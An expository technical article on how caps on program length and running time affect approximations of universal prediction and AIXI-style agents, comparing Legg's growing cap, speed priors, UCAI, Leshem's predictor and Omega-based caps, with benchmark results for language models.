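The same tasks were given to 105 language model configurations, up to GPT-5.6. The best scores on the input-output tasks were 92%. Claude Fable 5 was right on 99% of the questions it answered, but its safety filter refused some others. But the probabilities of 45 of the 46 models with readable probabilities were further from the exact mixture than those of a baseline that picks 0, 1 or the end at random.

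This result doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. The prompts mentioned a fixed program but did not give the language, the weights or the cap. The frontier models also ran with reasoning switched off or minimized when Ozelim and Zenil read their probabilities.

The total loss is a fairer measure, because it does not require a model to share the mixture's prior. By dominance, any mixture with a 20-bit cap loses at most 20 bits on the output of a program in its class. The language models lost more than 20 bits on 39.3% of about 24,000 sequences. But much of the loss came from predicting when the output would end. The share falls to 8.4% if only the predictions of 0 and 1 are counted.

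### Earlier experiments

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes an agent, usually known as MC-AIXI, that replaces the length cap with a cap on memory. It predicts with context tree weighting, which averages over rules in which the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. The number of recent bits a rule uses can vary with their values, so each rule has a tree structure. There are 458,330 possible structures for D = 5 and more than 200 billion for D = 6. The method computes the exact average over all of them, and its work per bit grows only in proportion to D, whereas a length cap can double the work with each bit added to the cap. To plan, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

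*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same approach, states that the approach can largely preserve AIXI's generality. For a fixed D, this is true only if the last D bits contain what the agent needs to know. A very short program can print a sequence that repeats 100 zeros followed by a 1, but with D = 24, a predictor that has seen 24 zeros cannot tell how many came before. It learns to give the next 1 a probability of about 1/77 and never predicts it. The repeated block of 1,000 coin tosses needs a long program, but the last 24 bits almost always identify the position in the block, so the predictor can learn the sequence after some repetitions. An agent's actions, observations and rewards all use up bits, so if each cycle takes eight bits, D = 24 covers only three cycles.

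In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents on short, randomly generated programs in a variant of Brainfuck. They ran each program as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. A program's chance of selection halves with each added bit, so the average needs no further weighting. They set no cap on program length but limited environments to 1,000 steps per cycle. About 90% of programs stayed within that limit, and they discarded the rest. An extra bit determined whether the sign of the rewards was reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

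A finite sample excludes most long programs even without a length cap. A sample of 10,000 programs has less than a 1% chance of including any particular 20-bit program. Some long programs will still be sampled, but an agent could fail completely in an important environment that was not sampled, and its score would not change. The scores can rank agents, as Legg and Veness intended, but they do not measure how close an agent is to the best possible result.

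Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of random programs. Their theory uses separate caps on program length, running time and output length. In the experiments, they generated each program as it ran and limited it to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. Each step added at most one instruction, so the time cap also limited program length to 1,000 instructions, or about 2,800 bits.

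Most of these programs were of little use for training, because only about one in 5,000 produced an output without a regular pattern. At that rate, the 64 million sequences used to train a network would include only about 12,800 such outputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues raised their share from 0.02% to 2.5% by changing the probabilities of the instructions, and proved that an uncapped mixture stays universal under such a change. They had not yet retrained the networks on the improved data.

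Larger networks predicted better, and all networks did worse on the output of longer programs. On data from context trees of depth up to 24, the largest Transformer matched the exact predictor. For general programs, nobody could compute the exact answer, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, which they call rather loose. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but they may still have done worse than the ideal predictor. Training on random programs also made Transformers slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions quickly got worse after symbol 256, where their training sequences had ended. Li and Teng's theory of approximate predictors addresses how far the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for such networks.

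### Reporting and checking a cap

These experiments show that a single number can't fully describe a cap. For example, "at most 13 instructions" means 37 bits in one code but a different number of bits in another. The designer should report the machine, the code, the length cap in bits, and the limits on time and memory. The designer should also state whether the time limit applies to a whole run or to each cycle, and what happens to the weight of programs that exceed it. If the designer removed any programs or selected the test data, they should give the rule they used, because selection alone made an exact mixture perform worse than equal guessing.

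The designer should also check why weight is lost, because a longer cap will not recover the weight of programs that are too slow. On data drawn from the learner's own prior, an exact implementation should reach the lowest possible expected loss, so a higher average loss over many tasks points to a programming error or a poor approximation. Tests on data from programs slightly longer than the cap then show how the learner behaves when the true program is excluded. On the real data, the designer should compare the learner with a very simple predictor.

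A truncated mixture can assign zero probability to something that later happens. Ozelim and Zenil found that, when more than one answer was still possible, 31% of the language models' wrong answers had zero probability under the exact mixture. They point out that a longer or slower program might produce such an answer.

Other symptoms have several possible causes. High loss on long programs can come from truncation or from low weight, since a mixture that gives the right program a low weight needs more data before it predicts well. A sudden drop in accuracy at a certain sequence length, as in the Transformers, can come from the training data instead of the cap on programs. The designer can find the cause by changing one limit at a time and repeating the test on the same data, because when several settings change together, a difference in the weighting can look like an effect of the length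 cap.

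## Choosing, raising and removing the cap

A designer who runs tests that change one limit at a time may learn that the length cap is too low. The simplest response is to choose a higher one. The designer can also let the cap grow with the data, or replace it with a penalty on slow programs.

### Setting a fixed cap

Each bit added to l can double the computing time, but it raises the maximum number of mistakes guaranteed for a weighted vote by at most one. The table's figures are for a prefix-free code, 1,000 steps per program for each prediction, and a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

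| | l = 10 | l = 20 | l = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, at most | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |
| Time per prediction | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 13 days |
| Mistakes by a weighted vote, at most | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Total squared error, at most | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| Observations an l-bit model needs to catch up | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Trials an agent may need, order of magnitude | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |

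The fifth row is about telling hypotheses apart. An l-bit model can start with almost $2^l$ times less weight than a very short one. If it predicts each observation better by 0.1 bits on average, it needs about 10 × l observations to catch up. The data requirement therefore grows slowly for a predictor, and computing time is the tighter limit, but an agent that has to find a password may run out of trials before it runs out of computing time.

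Extra programs are of little use when there is too little data to tell them apart. A million programs can print at most 32,768 different 15-bit strings, so on average at least 30 programs fit each string that any of them prints. A single program also hardly matters if it is too long relative to the data. After n bits of data, an eight-bit fair-coin model contributes $2^{-8-n}$ to the mixture, and a deterministic program longer than n + 8 bits contributes less than that, even if it has predicted every bit correctly.

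The time cap and the length cap share one computing budget, so raising one means lowering the other. With $2^{40}$ steps per prediction, a length cap of 20 bits leaves about a million steps for each program, and a length cap of 30 bits leaves 1,024. Both caps should be just large enough for the programs the designer has written for the required environments, except any long ones added by hand.

### Raising the cap when programs run out

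If the data contain no noise, the designer doesn't need to know the right length in advance. The predictor can start with l = 1 and add a bit whenever no program fits the data. At each cap that is too low, a vote makes at most l + 1 mistakes before eliminating every program. If the correct program has 20 bits and meets the time cap, the total is at most 229 mistakes, compared with 20 if the designer had chosen l = 20 from the start.

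Doubling the cap from 1 bit to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reduces the limit to 56 mistakes. But the final 32-bit cap allows up to 4,096 times as many programs as a 20-bit cap. Under either schedule, the predictor must run the new programs on all the past data before they can vote.

This rule fails on noisy data because the noise soon rules out the new programs too, so the cap rises forever without improving the predictions. A mixture over probability models never runs out of models, so the rule never raises its cap. The designer has to raise it on a schedule or after comparing the mixture's losses with those of a mixture with a higher cap.

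### A cap that grows with the data

Legg describes a predictor whose cap is simply the number of bits it has seen. After n bits, it does the following:

1. Run every program of at most n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps.
2. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and whose first n bits match the data.
3. Predict the next bit of the first remaining program, in order of length. If none remains, predict 1.

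This short predictor learns every sequence for which some program generates the n-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough n. Once n is large enough, the correct program is always among those that remain. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any of these that doesn't print the same sequence eventually contradicts the data or stops printing, and once every such program has done so, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

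The predictor can make many mistakes before that point. It follows one program at a time instead of taking a vote, so each mistake may eliminate only one program. If the correct program is 20 bits long, the predictor may work through about two million others first.

A long program alone does not prevent this predictor from learning a sequence. A random block of a million bits, repeated forever, needs a program of about a million bits, but that program is fast and the cap eventually exceeds its length. The predictor never learns the sequence constructed to defeat it, because that sequence's program, though short, takes too many steps. Legg showed that a predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n needs nearly n bits itself. This lower bound still holds because the class includes sequences that are slow to compute.

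Legg notes that one could replace $2^n$ with a faster-growing computable function, such as $2^{2^n}$, to include sequences that take longer to compute. But even with $2^n$, the predictor quickly becomes too slow to use. It runs about $2^{n+1}$ programs for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, or $4^{n+1}$ steps in all. At a billion steps per second, that takes four milliseconds after 10 bits of data, more than an hour after 20 and about 150 million years after 40.

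A slower schedule makes the same idea more usable. If the length cap is $\log_2 n$ and each program gets $n^2$ steps, there are fewer than 2n programs, and a prediction takes at most about $2n^3$ steps. Legg's argument still works, and the predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can print within $n^2$ steps. After 1,000 bits of data, a prediction takes about two seconds, but the cap is only ten bits. It reaches 20 bits after a million bits.

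At the end of the paper, Legg notes that learning in the limit becomes trivial if one limits the time for generating a sequence but not the time for predicting it, because a simple predictor then succeeds. Legg suggests limiting both and also asking how fast the predictor learns, though this makes the analysis much harder.

### Admitting environments gradually

An agent can also start with a few environments and add more as it learns. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extend their optimistic agent in this way in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has a short working list of environments and acts as if the most favourable one were true. The designer supplies an infinite list of further environments and a budget N(t) that grows without limit over time.

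The agent counts the cycles in which the environments on its working list predicted different rewards for the action it chose. While this count is below the budget N(t), the agent adds the next environment to the list. Otherwise, it waits for experience to resolve the existing disagreements before adding another.

When environments are deterministic and the agent considers only the next reward, every such disagreement eliminates at least one environment. Once the true environment is on the list, the agent can make a mistake only in a cycle where a disagreement occurs. Sunehag and Hutter prove that if the number of environments added also stays within N(t), and N(t)/t tends to zero, the agent's error rate tends to zero.

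A slower-growing budget limits errors more tightly but can delay adding the true environment. With N(t) = √t, the agent has at most about 1,000 disagreements in its first million cycles. But if the true environment is number one million on the list, the agent cannot add it before cycle $10^{12}$ and may act badly until then. With N(t) = t/100, the agent can add that environment after 100 million cycles, but the guarantee then allows an error rate of up to 1% forever. The agent could stop adding environments if it knew it had the true one, but Sunehag and Hutter point out that it typically cannot know this.

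Agents that plan further ahead can also make mistakes shortly before a contradiction or the addition of an environment. With a discount of γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the period before each such event lasts about 46 steps. The guarantee is weaker in random environments. Adding an environment can cause a long period of disagreement, and Sunehag and Hutter have no bound on its length, so they cannot show that the average number of disagreements tends to zero.

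They also build environments from partial rules, which they call laws. For suitable deterministic classes, the error bound then grows with the number of laws instead of the number of environments. If a world has 20 features and two possible laws for each, there are about a million environments but only 40 laws. When a designer can divide the world up this way, doing so lowers the error bound much more than removing a few bits from l.

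### An agent without a length cap

Katayama removes the length cap. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), considers infinitely many environment programs but restricts them to a language where every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus. Each environment therefore always returns an observation and reward in every cycle.

The agent still has to add up infinitely many terms. It can do so because long programs have little weight and the language's rules determine which programs are valid. The agent therefore knows how much weight it has not yet counted, although no general procedure can calculate this for a universal machine.

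Suppose the total future reward cannot exceed 1. After reading all programs of up to 20 bits, the agent has found a value of 0.30 for going left and 0.25 for going right, and the unread programs have a total weight of 0.02. The final values must lie between 0.30 and 0.32 for left and between 0.25 and 0.27 for right, so the agent can go left without reading further. If the two values were 0.300 and 0.295, it would need to read longer programs.

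Katayama implements this with exact real arithmetic, which represents a number as an endless stream of digits and computes each digit only when the program needs it. Katayama allows the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that a later digit can correct an earlier one without replacing it. With ordinary binary digits, the program might never be able to print the first digit of the sum of 0.010101… and 0.001010…, because a later carry could always change it.

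Ties remain a problem, because comparing two equal streams never ends. To break them, Katayama reduces each program's weight by a random fraction smaller than $2^{-64}$. For every action, some program fits the history so far and gives high rewards from now on only if the agent takes that action. The random reductions in these programs' weights make any two action values different with probability 1, so the comparison eventually ends.

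### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful because a typed lambda calculus can imitate any time-limited Turing machine, and UCAI has no limit on program length. The comparison is fair to AIXI on a capped mixture, because for any length cap l and time cap t, a suitable terminating language can express every environment within those caps and infinitely many longer ones.

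UCAI excludes environments that may compute forever within a single cycle. Katayama considers this a small loss, since a physical environment can still run an endless computation by performing one step per cycle. UCAI also excludes some computations that always halt, because no language that guarantees halting can express all of them. UCAI's predictions are computable, so Putnam's argument still gives a computable sequence that UCAI cannot learn.

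The more serious problem is that there is no useful bound on how long UCAI takes to decide, although it finishes with probability 1. A short program that always halts can still run for longer than the age of the universe.

Noise makes this worse, because UCAI's environments are deterministic. If each observation contains a fair coin toss, the shortest program that fits after 40 cycles will typically be about 40 bits long or longer. The agent may have to run around a trillion programs before the value of any action rises above zero. Katayama suggests that an agent with a deadline could choose at random among the actions that look best from the digits computed so far. Here all those digits would be zero, so the agent would act at random.

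Katayama still expects UCAI to do better under a deadline, because it skips long programs whenever short ones settle the choice and has no separate time limit for each program. Without that limit, however, a single slow program can use up all the time if the agent runs programs one after another. Running them in parallel avoids this, but the deadline then determines which programs the agent gets to consider, much as a length cap and a time cap would.

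The comparison with Hutter's actual AIXItl is less one-sided, and neither agent is better in every respect. AIXItl caps only policies and already counts environments that UCAI's language cannot express. UCAI has no cap on policies and requires no proofs, so the Gödel prior does not affect it. With a long enough horizon, it would also find the prime factors that a capped policy cannot compute in time. For a designer who caps policies, UCAI replaces the search for proven policies with exhaustive planning but loses AIXItl's fixed time per cycle.

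### Penalties on running time

A speed prior keeps all programs but gives slow ones less weight. Filan and colleagues define one as

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where t(p, x) is the time program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much weight as one extra bit of length. A 10-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps therefore has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes $2^{10}$ steps. The name comes from Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

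Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, comes from a search that runs in phases. In phase i, each program of ℓ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. Phase 34 takes about 580 billion steps in all and gives a 10-bit program 17 million steps, a 20-bit program 16,384 and a 30-bit program 16. With the same total number of steps, a fixed 20-bit cap would give every program about 557,000, which is far fewer than the phased search gives very short programs, and would exclude programs longer than 20 bits.

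Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior is, up to a constant factor, the sum of $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, so it penalises length twice. This does little harm on a deterministic sequence, but a program for random data has to contain the random bits, and the prior penalises each of them twice. Filan and colleagues found no useful error bound for Schmidhuber's prior in that case. For $S_{Kt}$, they prove that if a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, a predictor using $S_{Kt}$ makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ more mistakes than one that knows the source.

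The halving argument gives a concrete figure for a deterministic sequence. If an ℓ-bit program prints n bits in f(n) steps, a vote weighted by $S_{Kt}$ makes at most

$$\ell+\log_2 f(n)$$

mistakes. For a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this is 60 mistakes in a million bits. The designer pays 40 extra mistakes for not having to choose any cap.

Computing $S_{Kt}$ takes far longer than computing Schmidhuber's prior, because a long program can be fast and still have noticeable weight. After k phases, the uncounted part of Schmidhuber's prior is at most $2^{-k}$, while the corresponding bound for $S_{Kt}$ is 2/(k + 1). Guaranteeing that less than 0.01 is missing takes seven phases for Schmidhuber's prior and about 200 for $S_{Kt}$, which amounts to more than $10^{60}$ steps.

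Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time on any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. But the bound on that time includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where ℓ is the length of the program. For a 20-bit program, this factor is about a trillion. The bound therefore still grows exponentially with length, but with the length of the program that explains the data instead of a cap chosen in advance.

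Filan and colleagues compare this with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which fixes limits on both description length and running time as the data grow. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only sources within those limits.

### Averaging over programs that always finish

Leshem's predictor needs neither a length cap nor a time cap, because the primitive-recursive predictors it averages over always finish. It adds predictors slowly and has about 1,414 after a million bits. If they are listed in order of length, this corresponds to a length cap of only about ten bits.

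The method also avoids running each new predictor on all the past data. When a predictor joins, Leshem's rule treats its past losses as if they had equalled the average. The predictor then gains or loses weight only through its later predictions. A designer who raises the cap on any mixture of predictors can use the same rule, provided the agent does not need the new predictor's performance on old data.

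Legg's predictor with the growing cap is primitive-recursive, because it sets both limits before it runs any program. It is therefore on Leshem's list, so the error rate of Leshem's predictor is eventually almost as low. Legg's predictor eventually stops making mistakes on the sequences it learns, while the bound on Leshem's excess error grows with √N. But Leshem's predictor handles noise much better. If noise flips 1% of the bits of a primitive-recursive sequence at random, the error rate of Leshem's predictor tends to 1%, the best possible.

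Leshem notes that a trained language model with fixed weights is also a primitive-recursive predictor if its computation is suitably bounded. In a list ordered by length, the model would come far too late to be useful, so the designer would have to move it to the front. The guarantee applies to each fixed predictor, not to a series of ever larger models chosen as the data grow. Every computation finishes, but Leshem makes no claim about practical running times, which may be enormous.

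| Method | What it covers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed caps l and t | Sequences that a program within both caps prints | Up to $2^l\cdot t$ steps per bit |
| Legg's growing cap | Sequences whose n-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps | About $4^{n+1}$ steps after n bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Deterministic polynomial-time sequences | At most exponential in n; polynomial on these sequences |
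| $S_{Kt}$ | The same sequences and random sources with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential in n; at most exponential on polynomial-time sequences |
| Leshem's predictor | Competes with every primitive-recursive predictor on any sequence | Finite, with no practical bound |
| UCAI | Environments in a language where every program halts | Finite with probability 1, with no practical bound |

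### Very large caps from the halting probability

The opposite approach keeps a hard cap but makes it so large that almost nothing is lost. One suggestion is to store some digits of Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, the total weight of all halting programs on a prefix-free machine. The agent runs more and more programs for longer and longer until the total weight of those that have halted reaches the stored number. It then uses the time this took as its time cap.

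*Randomness* explains why this works. Suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 0.101, so that Ω lies between 0.625 and 0.75. The agent waits until the halted programs have a total weight of at least 0.625. If another program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is impossible. So every program of three bits or fewer that is still running will run forever.

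With n digits, the agent misses less than $2^{-n}$ of weight among halting programs of all lengths. Twenty digits would thus give a time cap and a length cap that together lose less than a millionth of weight. The length cap would be the length of the longest program that had halted so far. A predictor would need more digits as the data grew, because to find out whether a program ever prints its millionth bit, it has to put that program inside a longer one that counts the bits to a million and halts.

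No general procedure can compute the digits of Ω, because they could be used to solve the halting problem. A short program cannot supply them either. *Representations of Omega in Number Theory* cites Chaitin's proof that n digits of Ω contain about n bits of information that no program can compress.

Adding up the weights of programs as they halt gives only a lower bound on Ω. *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* points out that even someone who knew every halting program of up to N bits might not know any digit of Ω for certain, because longer programs can still change the early digits of the sum.

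The 64 digits that Calude and colleagues established for one small machine help little in finding a large cap, because a time cap of 100 instructions already keeps all of that machine's halting programs of up to 84 bits.

Guessing the digits doesn't work either. If the guess is too high, the agent waits forever, and if it is too low, the agent leaves out programs without warning. The same is true of the number h in Legg's predictor.
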